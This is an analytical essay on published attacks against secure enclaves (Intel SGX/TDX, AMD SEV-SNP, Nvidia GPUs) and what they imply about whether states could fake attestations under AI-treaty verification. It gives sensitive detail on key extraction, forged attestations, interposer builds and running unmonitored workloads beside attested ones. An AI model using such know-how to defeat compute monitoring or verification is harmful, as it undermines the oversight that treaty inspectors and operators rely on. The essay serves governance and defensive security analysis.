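# What published attacks on secure enclaves show about the hardware-exploitation capability of states

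## Secure enclaves, treaty parties and the lower-bound argument

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is a region of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from whoever runs the machine. Cloud companies offer TEEs so that customers can process medical or financial records on rented servers without the cloud company being able to read them. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Schneier (2025) describes a separation of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data.

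A TEE can also produce an attestation, a report signed by the chip that states which software the TEE loaded. AI governance researchers have therefore proposed using TEEs to verify treaties. A state could show its rivals what its AI data centres run without handing over the models or the data. But university teams have broken the leading commercial TEEs with cheap equipment, and the state under inspection would own the machines. Such a state can repeat those attacks. It may also have unpublished ones, though it is harder to judge how much weight to give that possibility.

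### How a TEE works

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the program that divides one machine into several virtual machines, can read everything inside each of them. A TEE uses hardware to prevent this. The worked example here is AMD's design, SEV-SNP, which the company describes in sufficient detail in a white paper (AMD, 2020). Other vendors' products have different components but follow the same broad plan.

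The processor keeps a table that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and it blocks writes from software that does not own the page. To protect data from being read, the processor encrypts it before sending it to the memory chips, which sit outside the processor. Each virtual machine has its own key, which a hardware random number generator creates and the processor holds in registers that software cannot read. A hypervisor that reads a protected machine's memory finds only ciphertext. It can still see which parts of memory the machine accesses (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*).

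Attestation then runs as follows.

1. The hypervisor asks a small security processor on the chip to load the starting contents of a new virtual machine.
2. The security processor computes a hash of those contents and their layout: a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. This fingerprint is the measurement.
3. The virtual machine, once running, asks for a report. It can add a little data of its own, such as a random number that the verifier has just sent, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as new.
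4. The security processor puts the measurement, the system details and the added data into the report and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against certificates that lead back to AMD, compares the measurement with the one it expected, and decides whether to trust the machine.

Attestation depends on keeping the attestation key secret. AMD's chips derive this key from a secret fused into the silicon and the version numbers of the firmware, so each chip has its own key and outdated firmware cannot pass as a newer version. Anyone who extracts a key can sign false reports with it and, as Gloria Z notes, can vouch for any software without having the chip.

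An attestation describes only what the TEE loaded at launch. If someone corrupts the software an hour later, the measurement stays the same. The report also does not cover anything the server is doing outside the TEE.

### The main products

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single application, while its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, as AMD's SEV-SNP does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel announced in October 2026 that it will drop SGX after its coming generation of server chips and concentrate on TDX. It will keep supporting existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

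AI workloads run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's product for protecting them is Nvidia Confidential Computing, which NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU needs a host processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV technology, and recommends SEV-SNP on AMD machines. To join the protected virtual machine, the GPU agrees on a session key with the driver and attests to its own identity and firmware. The driver and GPU then encrypt the data that passes between them. Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs, but Hopper systems with eight GPUs leave it unencrypted. Because the GPU depends on the host processor, an attacker who breaks the Intel or AMD part has broken the component on which trust in the GPU depends, even if Nvidia's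 own chip is flawless.

### Why treaty proposals use TEEs

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are attractive for treaties because they could provide both verification and secrecy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider how one country might test another's AI model in a TEE. The TEE could run only code that both sides have approved, and neither side would see the other's sensitive data. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that attest to their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange messages with servers around the world. They identify the chip's private key as the main security problem with this method, since anyone who extracted it could fake the location.

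Gloria Z describes a broader use, in which a data centre would declare its workloads and TEEs would attest that its GPUs run approved software with the safety filters and logging switched on. Purely mathematical proofs could in principle do the same job, but they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. TEEs already ship in commercial hardware, and companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp have designed private AI services around them.

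Both works leave the question open. Scher and Thiergart assume that the main adversary is a sophisticated, well-resourced state, most obviously the United States or China, and warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against such a state.

### What the vendors leave out of their promises

AMD's 2020 white paper covers an attacker who removes memory chips and analyses them offline, but places attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope, on the ground that they are "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources". SEV-SNP protects the contents of memory from tampering by controlling which software may write to it. Attacks on the bus might still succeed because an interposer, a small circuit placed between processor and memory, is not subject to that control.

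Researchers have since built interposers, but the vendors still treat such attacks as out of scope. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail read encrypted traffic on current server memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledged that the attack affected its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, but said that its earlier out-of-scope statement still applied. For the same reason, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would not release mitigations. It had given the same answer to a different physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

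Nvidia's wording is more qualified. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks". They count "basic" ones as in scope, and one of their stated goals is to leak nothing to interposers on the memory bus or on the link to the GPU. They don't specify the price or skill level that makes an attack sophisticated. The distinction may not help much in practice, because the GPU relies on the host processor. The TEE.fail researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, report that their attack on the processor's memory also broke GPU attestation.

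Excluding physical attacks is defensible as a commercial position. Cloud providers have locked cages, cameras and a reputation to lose, and vendors worry mostly about a rogue administrator at a keyboard. The exclusion still surprises people, and Schneier objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against exactly this kind of access. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) counted more than a dozen organisations whose public assurances about TEEs were confusing, misleading or false.

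This defence fails in a treaty, because the host, the party that owns and operates the machine, is under suspicion and also controls the cages and cameras. It can take a server out of the rack, spend a year on it, ruin it and start on another. AMD's argument about the resources an attacker would need offers no reassurance when the attacker is a government. The argument has also become less convincing even for attackers with fewer resources. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestations on Intel TDX using an interposer of the same name, whose parts cost $159.

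How much a cheating state could do with one extracted key depends on how the verifier keeps track of chips. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, observes that each SGX platform has its own key, so a leak compromises the identity of one processor. However, a remote verifier cannot tell whether a report came from the genuine chip or from someone holding its key. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine chip, the state can use one stolen key to sign false reports for a whole hall of servers. If the verifier keeps a register of chips and demands fresh reports from each one, the state has to break every chip it wants to misuse, which is slower and leaves more evidence to find.

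A state can also attack an enclave without an interposer, by compelling the vendor that creates and certifies its keys. Gloria Z argues that a treaty probably cannot rely solely on vendors headquartered in one country. A treaty party is a state together with the firms it can compel. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so the United States has this option and China does not, at least for these vendors' chips.

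### The lower bound

The argument from published attacks to state capability is short, and it helps to write it down exactly. Call a target one product, at one hardware generation and firmware version, together with one promise it makes: that memory stays secret, say, or that attestations are true. Let *P* be the set of targets that published attacks can break on a given date *t*, and let *S* be the set that a particular state can break on that date. Then

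*P*(*t*) ⊆ *S*(*t*),

that is, everything in *P* is also in *S*. The reasons are that the state can read the papers and that it can meet the conditions they set. *P* is therefore a lower bound on *S*: the least that a state must be assumed able to do.

States can read the published attacks, and a state that hosts the servers can also meet the conditions for using them. The attacks in the TEE literature mostly require control of the hypervisor and the startup firmware, and the physical ones also require some time alone with the hardware. A host has all of this from the first day, whereas most kinds of hacking are done by outsiders, for whom an attack that begins with full control of the victim's server is of little use. A host can also tolerate unreliable methods. One of the DDRop attacks, which exposes a protected machine's memory, works on about half of all attempts, and a host can try again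 when it fails.

Some states might still be unable to reproduce every published attack. A paper may withhold a crucial detail, or the method may depend on an instrument or skill that few laboratories have. A small state with rented computing power and no hardware laboratory might struggle. These obstacles look more likely to delay than to stop a state that runs AI data centres large enough to be relevant to a treaty.

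The argument gives no information about the rest of *S*. However many attacks have been published, a state could have many more or none beyond them.

Both sets are dated because a fix can remove a target from them. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack on SEV-SNP that required physical access and so fell outside AMD's threat model, but this time AMD released mitigations anyway, for several server lines, on 2 December 2025. Since the attestation key depends on the firmware version, a verifier can insist on the repaired version, and a machine still running the old one cannot attest that it has the fix. Gloria Z's rule is that verifiers should treat unpatched machines as insecure once a patch exists. The published attack therefore drops out of *P* for machines that have the fix and stays in *P* for those that lack it. For machines with the fix, it also drops out of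 *S*, unless the state has a variant that still works after the repair.

Variants of published attacks do appear. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack misdirects memory traffic inside AMD processors during startup and can forge attestations. Five months later *Mior* (2026) described another way to corrupt the same internal routing, which also results in forged attestations. Both attacks use software alone, so the exclusion of physical attacks is not the only weakness that treaty parties would have to consider. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, leaks data from protected virtual machines partly through gaps in AMD's earlier mitigations.

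Physical attacks that the vendors decline to fix stay in *P* until somebody replaces the hardware, because no firmware update will remove them. A treaty signed in 2027 would have to cover many servers bought before then.

*P* also lags behind current research. De Meulemeester and colleagues followed normal practice and told Intel and AMD about DDRop before they told the public, so for a time a working attack on current TEEs was missing from *P*. The published record on any given day therefore understates what university researchers can do, let alone intelligence agencies.

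### Three claims about states

Discussions of this subject tend to slide between three different claims, each of which takes more evidence to establish than the one before.

- (A) A state can repeat published attacks.
- (B) A state holds at least one unpublished attack on current TEEs.
- (C) A state can defeat a given verification system without getting caught.

Claim A states the lower bound in words. The relevant evidence is the attack budget, which consists of parts, instruments, skilled labour, failed attempts and access. A parts list alone understates what an attack requires, and the $159 figure for DDRop leaves out research and assembly. Claim A gains strong support when a second team reproduces a result or the first team gives away its tools. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the DDRop team said it was giving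 away its board designs, firmware and attack code. An attack that only its inventors could ever get to work would count against the claim.

Claim B does not follow from A, since copying an attack and finding one are different skills. Direct evidence for B would be a leaked document describing such an attack, or an exploit caught in use. Indirect evidence includes what states have done to other kinds of hardware, how many undisclosed vulnerabilities they keep and for how long, how far secret work has been ahead of public work in the past, and the pace of public discovery. If small academic groups broke current TEEs several times in 2026, it would be odd if a well-funded agency that tried had found nothing. That is an argument from plausibility, though, and it doesn't show which agencies have tried.

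The lack of published breaks is weak evidence against B, particularly for GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The lack of breaks may mean only that few outsiders have managed to examine the system.

The importance of B also depends on the state of *P*. Published attacks can already forge attestations on current Intel hardware, so a cheating host hardly needs a secret one. B starts to matter when vendors close the known holes, or when treaty parties commission hardened chips designed to resist every published attack. A cheat would then have only unpublished attacks left, and the safety of the scheme would depend on whether any exist.

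Claim C concerns a whole verification system, of which the TEE is one part, and it does not require B. A published attack would be enough to cheat if nobody ever inspected the servers, and some ways of cheating need no attack. Gloria Z points out that a host could run honest, attested software in one virtual machine and start a second, unmonitored one beside it. Conversely, a state with many secret attacks might still fail if inspectors seal the racks, meter the power, re-run random samples of the declared work and question the staff.

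Diverting a small share of a data centre's capacity can be enough to reach a treaty threshold. Gloria Z takes a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and supposes that 1% of the capacity is diverted. In about 100 days, the diverted share adds up to 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A verification system that reliably caught the misuse of half a data centre would still miss a diversion this small.

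Evidence on C must therefore cover the chance of detection. Attack papers provide little evidence on this, because nobody in the laboratory is trying to catch the attacker, but some of their details are useful. For example, earlier interposers for current memory had to slow the memory bus, which an alert inspector might notice, whereas DDRop runs at full speed. That difference has little bearing on A but could decide C. The most informative evidence would come from trials in which a team with a state's budget and unlimited access to the machines tries to cheat a working verification system while real inspectors look for signs of cheating.

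## Laboratory attacks on enclaves and what they cost

Most of the physical attacks in *P*, the set of targets that published attacks can break, exploit the memory bus, which is the wiring between a processor and its memory. A server has far more memory than would fit inside the processor package, so data must travel over the bus to separate modules, and anyone who can open the server can reach the bus. The table lists six such attacks from academic teams. Older servers use the DDR4 memory standard, and current ones use DDR5.

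| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membuster (2020) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Interposer; control of the operating system for the stronger versions | About $170,000 to buy the analyser | Shows which memory addresses a program uses |
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 and DDR5 | Altered memory module; control of the host's software | About $10 | Replays encrypted data, forges attestations |
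| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Interposer; control of the host's software | Under $50 | Reads and changes SGX memory, forges SEV-SNP attestations |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Interposer; control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Extracts a key and forges SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Interposer; control of the operating system kernel | Under $1,000 | Forges Intel attestations, extracts secrets from AMD virtual machines |
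| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Interposer; control of hypervisor and BIOS | $159 in parts | Forges TDX attestations, reads protected memory in TDX's default mode |

### From Membuster to WireTap

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, describe Membuster, an attack that broke an enclave on an Intel SGX machine by tapping the memory bus. Researchers had suggested this method before but knew of no case where anyone had used it to break an enclave. The processor encrypted the contents of memory but sent the addresses unencrypted. When a spell checker looks up a word, it visits a series of memory locations that depends on the word, so an attacker who records the addresses can work out what the user typed. Lee and colleagues tested the attack on the spell checker Hunspell and on Memcached, a program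 that keeps frequently used data in memory. A single uninterrupted run leaked most of the sensitive data.

Membuster could not read or alter the contents of memory or forge an attestation. SGX at that time authenticated everything it stored and kept a record of versions, with the top of the record inside the processor, so an attacker could not substitute altered or outdated data undetected. These checks limited the protected region to at most 93.5 megabytes on the chips then available.

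Server customers needed much more encrypted memory than the older SGX supported. The conference poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the server designs as a step back from SGX because they raised the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte but dropped the guarantees against tampering and replay. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from physical attacks, adds that the older encryption varied with every write and so resisted the kind of attack that appeared in 2025. Intel discontinued that encryption partly for performance reasons. The later attacks are cheaper than Membuster partly because the designs they target are weaker.

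BadRAM needed no analyser. Every memory module carries a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor. *When Memory Lies*, a talk by the BadRAM researchers, explains that altering this chip makes the processor use addresses for memory that does not exist. These ghost addresses lead to the same physical cells as addresses that the TEE protects. The processor does not guard the ghost addresses, so an attacker can use them to copy encrypted data out and put it back later. On AMD SEV-SNP, this let an attacker forge attestations. Intel's TDX and the server version of SGX resisted the attack because trusted firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts, as the researchers' summary *Rogue Memory* explains.

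The vendors released software fixes for BadRAM, but the same group at the Belgian university KU Leuven bypassed the SEV-SNP fix about a year later, in 2025, with Battering RAM. Its interposer leaves memory traffic unchanged during startup, when the firmware checks for duplicate addresses, and redirects it only afterwards. This time the attack also broke Intel's SGX. The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can repair the weakness, and they published everything needed to build the device.

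A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that only observes traffic on the memory bus, at almost the same time. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, the team obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, and its forged attestations passed Intel's own verification software. The team used a forgery to join the test network of a blockchain called Secret Network and obtain the secret seed shared only with trusted members. Both attacks applied to Intel's third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, which left open the possibility, for a few weeks, that newer servers were safe.

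### TEE.fail: recognising encrypted data

In October 2025 the WireTap team carried its method over to DDR5, under the name TEE.fail. The attack depends on a property of the encryption that the processor applies to memory. Write *K* for the memory key, *a* for the physical address and *m* for the data. The ciphertext is

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *m*),

and nothing else goes into it, neither a random number nor a count of earlier writes. Encryption of this sort is deterministic: as long as the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer on the bus cannot decrypt *C* but can tell when it comes round again. If the observer also knows which values a program is likely to store, a dictionary pairing ciphertexts with values follows, and from then on the observer can read those values at sight.

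A dictionary can work against cryptographic keys because of how programs compute with them, even though a 256-bit number has far too many possible values to list. Intel's attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one enclave, which holds a certification key that Intel has vouched for and uses it to certify the keys that sign reports. Each signature the enclave makes needs a fresh secret number *k*. To save time, the program handles *k* a few bits at a time, and for each piece it fetches one entry from a short table of precomputed values. If the pieces are four bits long, for example, the table has 16 entries and 64 fetches cover all of *k*. The observer can easily make a dictionary of 16 ciphertexts, match each fetch to a table entry, and so learn *k* piece by piece.

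The rest is school algebra, done modulo a public number *n*. A signature consists of two numbers *r* and *s*, which satisfy *s* = (*h* + *rd*)/*k*, where *h* is a hash of the signed message and *d* is the private key. Rearranged,

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r*.

Everything on the right is public except *k*, so one observed signature is enough. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key from a single signing operation on a machine that Intel rated UpToDate, meaning fully patched and trusted. With the key they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, on any computer, with no TEE running.

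Their result on Nvidia hardware matters most for AI treaties. The team took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as its own, without forging Nvidia's signature. This worked because the processor's attestation, which the team had forged, was what should have tied the GPU to the machine. The team then ran a language-model front end and a programming notebook without TEE protection while both passed Nvidia's attestation. A host could presumably do the same with a declared AI workload, and the attestation would then no longer be tied to the work being run. The host would still need a real GPU for every GPU identity it reported.

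TEE.fail achieved less on Zen 5, AMD's latest generation of server processors. These chips have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer can still read the encrypted data on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues used an interposer to extract signing keys from a standard cryptography library inside a protected virtual machine, which breaks the promise of secrecy, but they did not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

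A fix would require changing the encryption engine in the silicon, which Intel has indicated it cannot do with an update. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. Blockchain operators who rely on TEEs have started to check that a machine is in a reputable cloud provider's data center, or to accept only listed processors in places they know to be secure. These checks are sensible when the potential attacker is an anonymous person running their own server, but under a treaty the potential attacker is the host state, which controls the building.

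### DDRop: passing off old data as new

DDRop exploits a different gap, which randomised encryption alone would not close. Current memory encryption lacks freshness. The processor can check that data decrypts properly but not that it is the latest version. If a program stores a value at some address on Monday and replaces it on Tuesday, but Tuesday's write never arrives, Monday's ciphertext is still there. The key and address have not changed, so the processor decrypts Monday's value as normal. To detect this, the processor would need a trustworthy record of versions inside its own package, which the old SGX had and the server designs dropped.

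The DDRop interposer drops chosen writes to memory. It causes a bus error that makes the memory module discard the command, and blocks the signal that would have alerted the processor. Earlier interposers misdirected addresses, which DDR5's new command format makes impractical, so for a while DDR5 looked like a partial defence. According to The Hacker News, the researchers describe DDRop as the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

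The damage from a dropped write depends on which write the attacker chooses. Every virtual machine has page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into physical locations in memory. TDX encrypts these tables and lets only trusted firmware edit them, because they determine what memory the machine can reach. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first writes empty entries over the old contents. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps contents that the attacker prepared in advance. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

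The attackers used the access to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which exposes its memory in plaintext, and then restored the original data so that the victim's attestation looked untouched. With even odds on each attempt, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about 97%. TDX has an optional stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, which blocks this attack because the victim's data is encrypted under a different key.

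The second result was a forged attestation. The attacker tampers with its own virtual machine, replacing the recorded launch measurement with that of a legitimate program, and the firmware then signs the false measurement. The stronger mode does not prevent this, because the record is encrypted with the attacker's own key. A cheating host would want this result because it is trying to misdescribe its own workload. Breaking into someone else's virtual machine would not help it unless the verifier keeps secrets there.

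TEE.fail and DDRop also scale differently. A certification key stolen with TEE.fail can serve many machines unless the verifier keeps a register of chips. In the forgery demonstrated with DDRop, the genuine processor signs the report, so each cheating server needs its own interposer. An interposer costs only $159, but installing one on every server gives an inspector more to find. DDRop interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD systems, but the forged attestations came from TDX.

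### Attacks on AMD that leave no hardware behind

Even a search that found every interposer would not detect Mior. This attack corrupts the startup of AMD's SEV-SNP, when the security processor fills in the table that records who owns each page of memory. The ETH Zurich team redirected those writes to a graphics card's memory. They chose a graphics card because they believed that the security processor reads the values back to check them, and a card could return the expected values. Startup finished without an error but left part of the real table blank, including the entry that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor could then rewrite the protections.

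The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers could read and write a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. A run of 1,000 successes puts the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for the one set-up tested, which used a Zen 5 EPYC 9135 processor. In a separate test, the researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestations then described the harmless software. Ciphertext hiding was on and made no difference.

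The team considers the two previous generations, Zen 3 and Zen 4, potentially affected but did not test them because it had no set-up that let it change their BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. A state that buys thousands of servers and can pressure the firms that assemble them is less likely to face this obstacle.

*SKYFALL*, from ETH Zurich and Google, describes a narrower attack. AMD processors use a short hash of an address to predict where in the cache its data lies. When two addresses share a hash, the processor may briefly use the wrong data before detecting the error. *SKYFALL* shows that these hashes also exist for memory that ordinary software may never access, so a hypervisor can pick an address with a matching hash and sample what was there. The researchers recovered a virtual machine's saved register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they altered the victim's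 operating system to pause at the right moment. A treaty host could not do that unnoticed, because the altered system would have a different measurement. The researchers say that a known technique for running a virtual machine in small steps would work instead.

Skyfall cannot forge attestations, and it reaches only small parts of a virtual machine's memory. But it did recover decrypted microcode patches, the updates AMD sends to repair its processors. An attacker who reads them can study what AMD fixed and how, which may make the next flaw easier to find.

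Mior and Skyfall were among several such attacks. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) stops the security processor from getting the latest data in the main processor's caches, which lets an attacker read and write inside a virtual machine that has passed attestation. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes the security processor write values the attacker chooses. Fabricked, the April attack that misdirects memory traffic, is part of the same series of work at ETH Zurich.

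Vendors can often fix software flaws. AMD dated its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall 12 August 2026, and planned to give server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. A verifier who waits for these updates and then requires them should be safe from both.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) undermines that policy for AMD's Milan (Zen 3) processors. It describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation key. Since the key depends only on this secret and the firmware version, whoever holds the secret can compute the key for any version, including the one with the fix. An unpatched machine can then attest that it is up to date, so a published software attack can remain in *P* after the patch that was supposed to remove it.

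### Conditions that a host meets without trying

DDRop requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, which a host has from the start, and brief physical access to the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that attackers who do not own the server could gain access through dishonest technicians, supply-chain tampering, or government compulsion.

A host state needs none of these routes. It chooses the memory modules, which BadRAM alters, and can add the graphics card that Mior uses. Mior also relies on a modified BIOS that leaves certain settings unlocked, and defends this as fair because AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted. Under a treaty, nobody would object to this assumption, because the host would control the BIOS. Membuster requires the attacker to know the victim's program well, as a host would if both sides had to approve the code before it ran.

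A host may not be able to meet every condition these attacks require. If it has agreed to seals on its racks, it cannot freely install an interposer, and if it must attest to recent firmware, it cannot count on old flaws, except on Milan processors. Time constrains the host less. Schneier relays a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, and the DDRop board takes minutes to install, so inspectors who visit monthly would have to rely on their seals and cameras between visits.

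### What an attack costs to invent and to repeat

The parts for DDRop cost $159 per system in a batch of ten: $49 for circuit boards, $70 for electronic components and $40 for a small off-the-shelf controller. This excludes research and assembly labour, which makes up nearly the whole attack budget.

The team has not published its labour costs, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose the work took two person-years at $150,000 each, salary and overheads included. Labour then comes to $300,000, and the share of the parts in the total is

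159 / (300,000 + 159) ≈ 0.05%.

Two person-years is probably low, since it allows each of the paper's nine authors less than three months. But the parts are a small share of the total cost under any reasonable estimate of labor, from about 0.2% with half a person-year to about 0.01% with ten.

It helps to separate the cost of discovery, *D*, from the cost of each repetition, *r*. An attack on *n* servers costs about

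*D* + *nr*.

If *D* is $300,000 and *r* is $159, the inventor pays $300,159 to attack one server and $315,900 to attack a hundred, or $3,159 per server. A state that copies the attack avoids most of *D*, because the team has released its designs and code. For a hundred servers, it pays $15,900 for parts, plus wages for assembling and installing the boards. Headline prices are values of *r*, so they indicate how easily others can repeat an attack once it has been developed and published. This makes them good evidence for claim A, that a state can repeat published attacks.

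Claim B, that a state holds an unpublished attack, depends on *D*, which a parts list does not show. The papers give some indication of the effort involved. Intel's server processors need at least eight memory modules for TDX, but the TEE.fail equipment could monitor only one channel. Chuang and colleagues had to work out how the processor spreads data over its modules, change the operating system so that the data they wanted landed on the monitored channel, force that data out of the processor's caches, and synchronise the victim's execution with an old instrument not designed for the purpose. They soldered with tweezers and simple irons, so the tools were cheap, but the skilled labour was expensive.

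Failed projects are also missing from the published record. If a laboratory pursues four ideas and one works, the paper describes only that one, but the effort behind the discovery includes the other three. However, *STALEUS* has two authors, so a very small team can evidently make some discoveries if it knows AMD's internals as well as these two do.

On the same assumed figures, $30 million would pay for a hundred projects the size of DDRop. Any state likely to matter in an AI treaty could afford that, even if most of the projects failed. Finding enough skilled people would be harder than finding the money, and the estimate does not show whether any agency has tried.

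### Reading the fall in price

Membuster cost $170,000, and DDRop, six years later, cost $159, about a thousandth as much. These prices don't show that intelligence agencies are much further along than universities, even though universities have come so far on small budgets.

Membuster recorded addresses, while DDRop forges attestations, which Membuster's equipment and method could not have done at any price. The difference in cost therefore doesn't mean that the same attack became a thousand times cheaper. DDRop is more useful to an attacker, and it works against a TEE whose makers had removed some of its defences in the meantime.

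The starting figure of $170,000 is also high, because it is the purchase price of the most expensive analyser in Lee and colleagues' survey. They listed two others for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month. Measured from the cheaper rental, the fall in price is about fortyfold. That instrument was worse. At common DDR4 speeds, its 4 gigabytes of storage would fill with address traffic in less than a second, while the most expensive analyser's 64 gigabytes would last roughly 14 seconds. Even so, the real entry price in 2019 was closer to $6,500 than to $170,000.

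After that first drop, costs followed no trend. BadRAM cost about $10 in 2024. In 2025, Battering RAM cost under $50, and WireTap and TEE.fail cost under $1,000 each. DDRop cost $159 in 2026. The cost depends on what each method needs. A passive attack needs an analyser to record traffic, while an active one can work with a few switches.

States could always afford the $170,000 equipment. A government laboratory could have bought the best analyser in 2019 and used it on the server versions of SGX and TDX as soon as they shipped. The fall in price matters to dishonest technicians, small companies and hobbyists, but it adds almost nothing to what a treaty party could already do.

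The series is better evidence about how far to trust assurances that attacks are expensive. A published price is only an upper limit on the minimum cost of an attack, because the next team may find a cheaper method. The operators of several TEE deployments had told their users that physical attacks need expensive equipment in a carefully controlled laboratory. Chuang and colleagues set out to test this claim and called the $170,000 figure vastly overestimated. A verifier who hears that an attack on a new chip would cost millions should ask whether anyone has tried to do it for less.

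There is less reason to worry about secret attacks on current Intel servers because published ones can already forge an attestation with $159 in parts and some skilled work. An unpublished method would still give the host a real advantage over inspectors if it were harder to detect or didn't require opening ten thousand servers.

A secret attack would be more useful against AMD. TEE.fail extracted secrets from virtual machines on Zen 5 processors but not the attestation key, DDRop forged attestations on Intel's TDX, and a fix for Mior is being prepared. If AMD's repairs for the software attacks of 2026 all hold, none of the attacks described here would forge an attestation on a fully patched Zen 5 server. The parties to a treaty might then reasonably prefer such servers, and a host that wanted to cheat while using them would need an unpublished attack.

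## Attacks that university laboratories rarely attempt or publish

University groups have published almost no invasive attacks on server processors. An invasive attack opens the chip package and probes or alters the silicon, so it can reach secrets that never cross a memory bus, such as the fused secret from which AMD's chips derive their attestation keys. If there are few papers because the attacks are too hard, states probably can't do them either. But if academics merely lack the equipment, or if the people who have it don't publish, the shortage of papers is weak evidence about what states can do.

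### What a failure-analysis laboratory can do

Chipmakers run failure-analysis laboratories to find out why a chip has stopped working. An attacker can use the same instruments on a healthy chip.

- Acid or fine grinding removes the packaging and exposes the silicon. With enough care, the chip still works afterwards.
- An electron microscope photographs the circuit layer by layer. This destroys the chip but reveals its wiring and sometimes the data it stores.
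- In microprobing, very fine needles touch the internal wires and pick up signals while the chip runs.
- A focused ion beam cuts wires or lays down new ones, so an attacker can route a signal around a tamper sensor, for example.
- In laser fault injection, a pulse of light makes the circuit misbehave at a chosen moment, perhaps just as it checks a signature.

Imaging a chip can help an attacker obtain its attestation keys. Intel's factories write root secrets into a chip by burning out tiny fuses, and the burnt fuses look different under an electron microscope. According to Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, reading the secrets this way is quite possible with the right skills and a high-resolution instrument. The process destroys the chip, but anyone who has its unencrypted keys can impersonate it to a remote service. Intel therefore encrypts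 the secrets before burning them in.

Public figures for the cost of the instruments are old. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* put the price of an electron microscope at around $70,000 in 2010, and Wilson's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (2010) gave a rate of $350 an hour. Circuits are much finer now, so the instruments that can work on them presumably cost more, but a state that builds AI data centres could afford them.

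Some universities also have access to these machines. In his Cambridge thesis, *Semi-invasive attacks*, Skorobogatov (2005) thanks the materials science department for access to its focused ion beam, and the companies NDS and Hitachi for supporting the purchase of other equipment. So money is only part of the explanation. A server processor can cost thousands of dollars, and an invasive project may ruin many. A doctoral student who spends two years on such a project and fails has little to publish. Researchers also keep finding easier attacks, such as the software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*.

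A post on the chip-design site Design & Reuse (2020) says that the most advanced techniques, including ion-beam editing and laser probing, typically come from national laboratories or other state-funded groups. The claim is plausible, but a generalisation from an industry blog is much weaker evidence than a documented case.

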